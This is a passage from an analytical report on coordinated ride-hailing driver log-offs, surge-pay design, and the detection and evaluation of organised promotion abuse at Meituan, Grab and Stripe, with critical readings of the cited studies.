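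We can't tell from the fares why cars were scarce, because the data doesn't include the number of drivers online. Passengers from a full train could occupy every waiting car for ten minutes and cause a similar jump in fares, as could a pricing algorithm that overreacts to small shortages. Seat counts help to rule out a rise in demand at airports, but only if a constant share of passengers wants an Uber. The search also relied on a single confirmed case. Without comparable data from places where drivers are known not to coordinate, we can't tell how often the same pattern arises without coordination. Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that some of the surges they found may not be artificial.

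Their simulation of 160 drivers reproduces the short evening surges, but its drivers follow the strategy that is best for the group. The simulation therefore assumes the cooperation that the fares are supposed to be evidence of, so it doesn't settle the question either.

Repeating the study would be harder today because riders can be quoted different prices for the same trip. Consumer Reports (2026) had volunteers look up the same Uber and Lyft routes at the same time. It found that prices differed by as much as 50% on some routes, and that the median difference between the highest and lowest price groups on 30 routes was 42.4%. Researchers could still see when prices surge if one rider always pays 20% more than another. But a discount that comes and goes would look like a fast price change, so they would have to compare many accounts to tell the two apart.

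### What the platform can measure

A platform has the data that Schröder and colleagues lacked. Lior Zalmanson, a professor who studies ride-hailing drivers, told Youn that only Uber could detect these patterns with near certainty.

Even so, most of the detectors in the earlier sections would find nothing, because the accounts belong to real drivers making real trips and the fare formula responds to a shortage as its designers intended. Any driver may go offline at any time. Gizmodo notes that the companies' policies prohibit manipulating the app, but the drivers agree to do so in a parking lot, where no server records the agreement. As with the fake clickers on Taobao, the evidence is in how the accounts behave as a group.

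Suppose 130 drivers are waiting and each has a 2% chance of going offline in a given minute. We would expect two or three log-offs a minute, so 100 in one minute can't be a coincidence. They could still have an innocent common cause, such as a mobile network failure or a strike. On 7 February 2026, thousands of drivers for Ola, Uber and Rapido in India went offline for six hours to demand minimum fares, according to *No cab service today* (2026). The unions had announced the protest in advance, but an alarm that counted only simultaneous log-offs would have flagged all the drivers who took part.

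Quick returns distinguish the airport drivers from strikers, who stay away for hours. A network failure could also produce quick returns, so the platform should check whether the drivers return when the fare peaks. Drivers who come back after one minute on Monday and four on Tuesday, each time at about the same surge fee, are probably watching the price. The evidence is stronger if the same accounts do this every night without leaving the lot.

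The platform can also measure how much the log-offs changed the fare, whatever the reason for them. Suppose there are 40 requests and the number of drivers online falls from 130 to 5. Under the formula above, the surge fee rises from zero to 87.5% of its maximum. If the platform recalculates the fare using the drivers who were online two minutes earlier, the surge disappears. If requests rose to 200, both calculations would still produce a surge.

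Drivers who expect this check can stagger their log-offs or stay online and decline trips. Zalmanson's team found drivers in 2016 and 2017 who tried to create surges by avoiding certain areas. These tactics are harder to detect but harder to organise, and a smaller group causes a smaller surge.

Punishing the drivers is awkward even when the evidence is good, because removing 130 of them from the airport would create the shortage they had been faking. The platform also takes a share of each fare, so it may not lose money from the surges as long as riders keep booking.

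### Paying surges as a multiple or a fixed amount

Platforms can instead change what drivers gain by withholding service. *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2019) analyses this incentive for an individual driver who refuses some trips in the hope of better ones. It compares multiplicative surge pay, which multiplies the normal pay for a trip, with additive surge pay, which adds the same amount to every trip. Nazerzadeh worked at Uber, which was moving from the multiplicative to the additive rule.

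Suppose a driver normally earns $1 a minute and can get a 10-minute or a 40-minute trip.

| Payment rule | 10-minute trip | 40-minute trip |
|---|---|---|
| No surge | $10 | $40 |
| Multiplicative, 1.6 times normal pay | $16 | $64 |
| Additive, normal pay plus $15 | $25 | $55 |

Under either surge rule, the platform pays $80 in total for one short trip and one long trip. If the surge ends within 10 minutes, a driver who takes the short trip earns the normal rate for the next 30 minutes. Ignoring waiting time, she makes $16 + $30 = $46 in 40 minutes under the multiplicative rule, compared with $64 for the long trip, so she has a reason to refuse the short trip and wait for a long one. Under the additive rule, she makes $55 in those 40 minutes whichever trip she accepts.

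The result reverses if the surge lasts the whole 40 minutes. Four short trips then pay $64 under the multiplicative rule, the same as the long trip. Under the additive rule the four short trips pay $100, so the driver earns more by refusing the long trip.

Garg and Nazerzadeh call a payment rule incentive compatible if drivers earn the most by accepting every trip. In their model the market switches at random between surge and normal periods, and the rule that achieves this during a surge has the form

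$$w(\tau) = m\tau + z\,q(\tau),$$

where τ is the length of the trip, $m$ and $z$ are constants, and $q(\tau)$ is the probability that the market is back to normal when the trip ends. If surges last 15 minutes on average and normal periods an hour, $q$ is about 45% for a 10-minute trip and 77% for a 40-minute trip, and it never exceeds 80%. The second term therefore levels off for longer trips, which is why a fixed bonus approximates it well.

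When surges pay far more than normal periods, drivers will refuse long trips before a surge so that they are free when it starts. No payment rule for normal trips can prevent this without narrowing the gap in earnings.

Garg and Nazerzadeh also tested the two pay rules using data from 503,383 trips by 3,811 drivers for RideAustin, a nonprofit in Texas that used multiplicative pay. They compared each driver's earnings over the 90 minutes after accepting a trip with those of another driver who had been free nearby. Even at high surge levels, drivers would often have earned more by refusing short trips. Additive pay would have raised the value of short trips during high surges by about $15 an hour. This estimate assumes that drivers wouldn't have changed their behaviour, and RideAustin never tried the additive rule. The researchers also had to use the places where drivers' last trips had ended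 to infer who was free.

The model assumes that a driver knows how long a trip will take before accepting it, which was often untrue in 2019. This assumption is more realistic now that, according to what Uber told WUSA9, drivers see their pay and destination in advance. A more serious limit is that the model has only one driver, whose decisions can't affect the surge, so it doesn't cover group log-offs.

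Additive pay may even encourage coordinated log-offs. The airport drivers described their surges as $10, $12 and $19, which suggests they were already receiving a fixed amount per trip. In the example, a log-off that triggers a surge is worth $15 to a driver with a 10-minute trip under the additive rule, but only $6 under the multiplicative one. Drivers who don't know which passenger they will get also find it easier to cooperate when everyone receives the same bonus.

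### Rules against the quick return

Drivers profit from logging off only if they can come back while the fare is high. *Driver collusion in ride-hailing platforms* (2023) therefore proposes a freeze period, during which a driver who has gone offline can't return. Anyone who stays online can then take riders at the raised fare, so drivers have less reason to trust each other. According to the paper, a freeze of the right length can end collusion at no direct cost to the platform, unlike paying drivers a bonus not to collude.

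The freeze also penalizes drivers who go offline to use the toilet or whose phones lose their connection. A platform could reduce this problem by imposing a freeze only when many drivers in the same lot go offline together. It could also base the surge on the average number of drivers over the past ten minutes. If all 130 drivers went offline for two of those minutes, the average would drop only to 104. However, the fare would also respond more slowly to real shortages.

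*When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026) reviews other work on log-offs, including a proof that a price floor removes the price cycles that log-offs cause. The Indian strikers were demanding minimum fares for their own reasons, so a price floor may both defend against manipulation and give drivers something they want.

### When drivers know the rules

Drivers need some idea of how fares respond to supply before they can exploit that response. An EU directive will require platforms to tell them more by explaining the main parameters of automated decisions, including those that affect pay. Member states must put the directive into national law by December 2026.

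Wang and Fielbaum simulated the effect with 500 drivers in Manhattan. A language model made each driver's decisions, with the goal of maximising that driver's income. The platform offered idle drivers money to move to other areas. When the language models had access to the platform's rules, the share of offers they declined fell from about 80% to 25%. Disclosing the rules reduced the platform's profit by 3.7% if it sent drivers to places where it had just lost requests, but did not reduce profit if it planned the moves from a demand forecast.

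This suggests that publishing the rules needn't hurt a platform whose rules are well designed. However, the simulated drivers had no memory and each pursued its own income, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether disclosure would help real drivers organise a log-off.

Drivers in the same place may no longer receive the same surge pay. In a collective lawsuit in Amsterdam, drivers accuse Uber of using an opaque algorithm to set pay for each driver and trip. The Insider's *Водители Uber подали в суд первый в своем роде иск* ("Uber drivers file a first-of-its-kind lawsuit") describes a London driver who was offered £23 for a trip when his colleague was offered £27. Uber attributes such differences to location data, dynamic pricing, promotions and tests, and denies that they depend on a driver's history. If pay does vary this much, drivers in a parking lot can't count on everyone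 getting the same surge, which should make a log-off harder to organise. Drivers would also find it harder to check whether the platform is treating them fairly.

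## Detecting promotion abuse while it is under way

When resellers buy up discounted stock, such as subsidised beer, the shop loses the value of the discount that day, whether or not it uses any models. Their orders mislead a demand model only if they enter its training data. Suppose a shop sells 100 kettles a week at £20 and 250 at £15, but resellers bought 100 of the 250. A model trained on all the orders learns that the discount raises sales by 150%, although it raised sales to ordinary customers by only 50%.

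Such a change can be hard to notice. In an example from *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (2021), altered sales records lowered the demand forecast on which a supermarket would base its orders for a product. A statistical check for unusual data gave nearly the same result as before the alteration, because the model adapted to what looked like lower demand.

### Beer, milk and instant noodles

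In *PromoGuardian*, Li, Han and colleagues (2025) studied promotion abuse on Meituan, a Chinese shopping platform with more than 470 million users. They estimate that the abuse costs Meituan about $10 million a year. They analysed 315 cases from the second half of 2024, involving 5,373 people. Most reports came from delivery drivers and from the local dealers who hand out Meituan's orders in their shops. For instance, a driver might notice that one dealer kept receiving unusual quantities of the same product.

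The cases involved two kinds of abuse. In "stocking up", an organiser gets around a purchase limit by recruiting other people to order cheap oil, milk or beer, which the organiser then resells. In "cashback abuse", a dealer who earns a bonus on sales recruits friends, relatives or strangers to place small orders, often one or two a day for weeks. Li and colleagues found stocking up in 268 cases and cashback abuse in 216, so at least 169 cases involved both.

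The recruits are hard to detect because they are real customers placing real orders. In the previous month, 82% of the people involved had also bought something without a promotion. Some don't know that they are breaking a rule. A summary of each account's whole history will mostly reflect ordinary shopping, so detection has to rely on what the recruits have in common.

### Eight ways to be connected

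PromoGuardian connects two customers if they bought the same product on the same day and also share at least one of eight things: the order location, a shared link, delivery details, the dealer's shop, a group chat, the promotion, the coupon type or the dealer's sales incentive. Honest customers are often connected too, because they can use the same promotion to buy the same product. But 61% of honest customers' transactions involve only one of the eight, while 75% of fraudsters' transactions involve more than two.

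Each relation $r$ between customers $i$ and $j$ has a weight,

$$w_r^{ij} = \frac{n_r(i,j)}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad m = \max(n_r(i),\,n_r(j)),$$

where $n_r(i,j)$ is how often the two appear together in that relation on the same day, and $n_r(i)$ is how often customer $i$ appears in it at all. If Ana and Ben each ordered through the same shop ten times, eight of them on the same days, their weight is about 0.8. The second factor is supposed to reduce the weight of small samples. Li and colleagues want 80 matches out of 100 to count for more than 8 out of 10, but their formula gives 0.80000 and 0.79996. It makes a real difference only for customers with one to three orders. Two people who each ordered once, on the same day, get 0.73 instead of 1.

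The system learns a list of numbers for each relation, multiplies it by the weight and joins the eight lists to describe the connection. A graph neural network then builds each customer's embedding from her connections and learns which neighbours should count most. Every customer starts with the same embedding, so the network doesn't use how much anyone bought or paid. Li and colleagues left out purchase and payment figures because these change with every promotion.

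An autoencoder, the kind of network that Walmart also tried on prices, then tries to reconstruct the embeddings. PromoGuardian flags the 1.2% of customers whose embeddings the autoencoder reconstructs worst, along with anyone strongly connected to them. Li and colleagues chose 1.2% because about 1.5% of Meituan's customers are on its list of fraudsters. Because this share is fixed, the system, like LoRec, flags somebody even in a week without any abuse.

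### Known fraudsters and new ones

Li and colleagues trained the system on one week of orders and tested it on the next, with data from 5.7 million customers. The table compares it with five other graph-based methods, including FRAUDAR and GFDN from the Taobao tests. All figures are percentages. The last column, calculated from the counts in the paper, covers only flagged accounts that were previously unlabeled.

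| Method | Precision | Recall | Precision on unlabelled accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| COFRAUD | 13.9 | 18.6 | 3.8 |
| DiG-In-GNN | 17.3 | 16.5 | 4.1 |
| GFDN | 32.3 | 43.1 | 11.7 |
| FRAUDAR | 46.7 | 47.7 | 18.9 |
| GraphSAGE | 61.1 | 18.2 | 26.6 |
| PromoGuardian | 91.1 | 69.9 | 72.2 |

The last column best shows what a new detector adds, because Meituan already knew about the labelled fraudsters. By that measure, more than a quarter of PromoGuardian's new flags were wrong. Meituan's staff estimated this figure by checking a sample of 100 groups and extrapolating. The comparison also put some competitors at a disadvantage, because DiG-In-GNN could use only three of the eight relations, and Li and colleagues restricted GFDN's settings so that it would finish in time. But PromoGuardian's lead is too large for these restrictions to explain all of it.

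Most of the wrongly flagged customers in the groups the researchers examined had bought a popular product from a shop where fraud was also going on. Before punishing anyone it has flagged, Meituan applies separate rules about how often they buy and how much they spend. These rules rated only 479 of the roughly 8,400 false positives as medium risk. Li and colleagues call this acceptable, although a medium-risk rating meant a one-month ban in a case they describe.

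PromoGuardian mostly missed small groups. Of the misses that the researchers examined, 85% involved fewer than ten people, and the largest group had 26 members spread across five shops. Meituan's older model, which uses 239 statistics about each customer's purchases, could catch such people, and its results are one source of the labels. Small groups that both models missed don't count against PromoGuardian's recall.

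### A week on Meituan's live orders

Meituan ran the system for a week in November 2024. Each day the system analysed the previous seven days of orders and flagged an average of 37,517 people, which led Meituan to block 72,734 transactions. Li and colleagues estimate that the system avoided losses of $27,945 a day, compared with $17,534 for GFDN, the best of the other methods. Their reported precision of 93% measures only how often a flag matched the result of Meituan's automatic risk rules.

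The savings are also uncertain. Over a year, $27,945 a day would come to $10.2 million, slightly more than the estimated total cost of promotion abuse on Meituan. The week measured may have been unusually busy, or the estimate may cover only the losses that remained after existing defences. The calculation also assumes that people whose orders fail don't try again from another account.

Daily updates are too slow for some of this abuse. In one case, three dealers in the same city organised 319 people. One dealer's 96 recruits placed 183 orders for drinks, often within half an hour, so a list updated the next day couldn't have stopped the first batch. The list could still stop the same people from joining the next promotion, or interrupt the group's cashback orders, which continued all week. The group's 2,565 orders cost Meituan $1,023. Meituan banned 162 people for six months and 101 for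 one month, and warned the other 56. Li and colleagues don't report how long groups operated before the system found them.

To protect a demand model, Meituan would need to identify abusive orders, not just the people who placed them. About 76% of the people flagged in the live week also bought products without a promotion. If Meituan quarantined all their orders, it would remove genuine demand from the training data along with the fake demand.

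### Counting warning signs where the money comes out

*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) describes a much simpler method used at Grab, a ride-hailing and payments company in Southeast Asia. It needs no labels or neural network. Attackers can create thousands of customer accounts cheaply, but they have to get the money out through drivers or merchants who have passed identity checks. Each additional driver or merchant costs about as much as the last, so attackers reuse a few of them. He and Loh call this the "Fraudster's Trilemma": an attack can't be large, be cheap and spread its proceeds over many recipients all at once.

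The method counts a warning sign, such as a fare paid mostly with a promotion code or a phone that has been tampered with. Honest customers show these signs too, so a single one means little. For each driver or merchant, the method calculates a smoothed rate,

$$\tilde p = \frac{\text{risky} + M p}{\text{all} + M},$$

where "risky" is the number of transactions with the warning sign, "all" is the total number, $p$ is the platform-wide share of risky transactions, and $M$ is the average number of transactions per driver or merchant. This is like adding $M$ imaginary transactions with the normal share of warning signs to everyone's record.

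Suppose $p$ = 2% and $M$ = 50. A driver with 3 risky trips out of 10 has a smoothed rate of (3 + 1) / (10 + 50) = 6.7%. A driver with 60 out of 200 has a smoothed rate of (60 + 1) / (200 + 50) = 24.4%. The raw rate is 30% for both drivers, but three risky trips could easily be a coincidence.

The method then compares the smoothed rate with the normal one:

$$z = \frac{\tilde p - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/\text{all}}}.$$

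The first driver's z-score is 1.1 and the second's is 22.6. A score above 5 would be extremely rare if trips were independent, but a promotion at a shopping centre, for instance, affects all the drivers nearby. During quiet periods, the highest scores at Grab were between 20 and 30, so He and Loh recommend an alarm level of 40. The second driver would need almost 490 trips at the same 30% rate to trigger the alarm, while a driver whose trips were all risky would need 84.

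When a new trip arrives, the program adds one to the driver's total, adds one to the risky count if the trip is risky, and recalculates the score. This takes the same time no matter how many drivers there are, so the method could run continuously. The platform-wide values $p$ and $M$ also change, but slowly enough to update once a day. He and Loh's tests recalculated the scores only once a day, so they don't show how well continuous updates would work.

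### Two replays and one live incident

In a replay test, researchers feed a detector the records of a past incident in order, as if it were happening now. He and Loh replayed two incidents at Grab. In the second half of 2025, attackers used promotion codes to pay for fictitious trips with colluding drivers. The table shows the results for one day near the peak, for which Grab's staff eventually confirmed 3,337 fraudulent accounts.

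| Alarm level | Drivers flagged | Accounts flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (flag everyone with the sign) | – | Over 20,000 | 16% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 84 | 3,650 | 91.0% | 99.6% |
| 40 | 59 | 3,196 | 93.7% | 89.7% |

At the recommended level, the method wrongly flagged 202 accounts. Analysts had 59 drivers to review, each with a list of suspicious customers, instead of more than 20,000 accounts.

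In the other incident, in early 2025, attackers topped up accounts with stolen credit cards and spent the money at colluding merchants. Using signs of device tampering, the method flagged seven merchants and 466 accounts, including 81 of about 145 fraudsters on a police list. Only 17% of the flagged accounts were on that list, but the list was incomplete. About 15 months later, He and Loh checked 20 of the other 385 accounts and found that Grab had deactivated all 20. They conclude that precision was at least 87%. This is plausible, but Grab had banned many of these accounts in connection with later fraud, which doesn't prove they took part in this incident.

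He and Loh report a detection time of one day for both incidents, the shortest time that a replay in daily steps can measure. In the credit card case, the surge in flagged accounts came 10 to 14 days after the surge in top-ups. The method can't detect stolen money until the thieves spend it.

Neither replay produced false alarms in quiet periods at the recommended level. He and Loh checked more than 30,000 daily scores from such periods and found none above about 30. The false-alarm rate could still be as high as roughly one in 10,000, or ten false alarms a day on a platform with 100,000 drivers.

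The live deployment is harder to interpret. The promotion abuse peaked in October and early November 2025, then fell when Grab paused some promotions. Grab gradually brought them back in December and activated the system on 19 December, alongside other rules against the same attack. The system flagged up to about 300 accounts a day at first and later only a few occasionally, and the abuse never returned to its peak. The system may have prevented a second wave, but the other rules could also have done so, or the attackers could have moved on while the promotions were paused. He and Loh report precision for the replays but not for the live weeks.

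The formula seems to have mattered little in these incidents. When He and Loh ranked drivers and merchants by their number of risky transactions, they got the same ones as the formula did with an alarm level of 40. The formula helped more in a test with simulated attacks on Amazon review data, where its precision was 92%, compared with 57% for plain counts. Plain counts can wrongly flag large honest sellers, who collect many warning signs just because they have many customers.

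An attacker who knows the method can mix in honest transactions. A driver with 84 risky trips would drop from 40 to about 34 by adding 84 ordinary ones, though those trips take time. Someone promoting a single kettle with fake clicks has fewer options, because all the clicks have to go to the kettle. He and Loh expect their method to work against this kind of manipulation too, but haven't tested this. A shop could use clicks from new accounts as the warning sign.

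### Letting some of the fraud through

The standard test of a system like Grab's would be a controlled experiment, with the system switched on for some customers or regions and off for others, but He and Loh rule this out because Grab would have to let known attacks through. A replay avoids this problem and can show when an alarm would have gone off. However, the attackers in a replay can't react, so it can't show whether they would have given up, changed tactics or come back with new accounts. It also covers only incidents that somebody noticed.

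Blocking transactions also makes later evaluation harder. As *SR-Fraud* (2026) points out, a platform eventually learns about fraud it missed, for example when cardholders dispute a payment, but it never learns how a blocked payment would have turned out. Choosing what to investigate causes a similar problem. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers who investigate only suspicious claims can learn the wrong characteristics of fraud, and recommends selecting some claims at random.

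The payment company Stripe estimated its fraud model's accuracy by letting through a small random share of the payments the model flagged for blocking, as Manapat explains in a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. In his example, the model flags 100,000 of a million payments, and the company lets 5,000 of those 100,000 through. If 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, the model's precision is 80%, which means about 80,000 of the flagged payments were fraudulent. If the company also finds 10,000 frauds among the payments the model accepted, recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. The company can set a budget for the losses, such as $10,000 a month, and spend most of it on borderline payments.

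So controlled tests are possible for individual payments. But Manapat warns that his calculation requires independent events. If a thief tries a card ten times in a row, the company should let the whole session through or block all of it. In an organised attack, thousands of accounts may be linked. Letting 5% of them through would help show whether the flags were correct, but not what the attackers would have done without the defence, because they would still see 95% of their transactions fail. To find that out, the platform would have to let the whole attack proceed, so He and Loh's objection still holds for that question.

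Statistical estimates can replace some of these tests. Tocker (2022), in *Virtual Control Group*, matches blocked payments with accepted ones that have a similar predicted risk of fraud. On public credit card data, the estimated share of fraud among 100 blocked payments was off by 3.3 percentage points on average. In simulations where the risk model had the wrong form, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 76% of the time. The method also needs accepted payments that resemble the blocked ones, and these may not exist if a platform blocks an entire attack. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses inferred risk for blocked payments to improve a fraud detector's precision by an average of 3.36 percentage points, but cautions against treating these inferences as facts.

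Simulations also need real data to check their results against. *PixSim* (2026), which simulates fraud in Brazil's instant-payment system, found no public figure for how much fraud banks prevent before payments settle. It can compare defences under the same assumptions, but its absolute results cannot be checked against such a figure.

Replays of past attacks are therefore better evidence that a monitoring system would have flagged an attack within a day than that it would have prevented a particular loss. Recommendation systems should be easier to test than payment systems, because leaving a suspicious product in the rankings for a few days costs much less than accepting stolen cards. A shop could cap the exposure of a random half of its flagged products, leave the other half uncapped, and compare their later sales, returns and complaints. The two halves would compete for some of the same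 recommendation slots, so the shop would have to randomise whole product categories to get a clean comparison.
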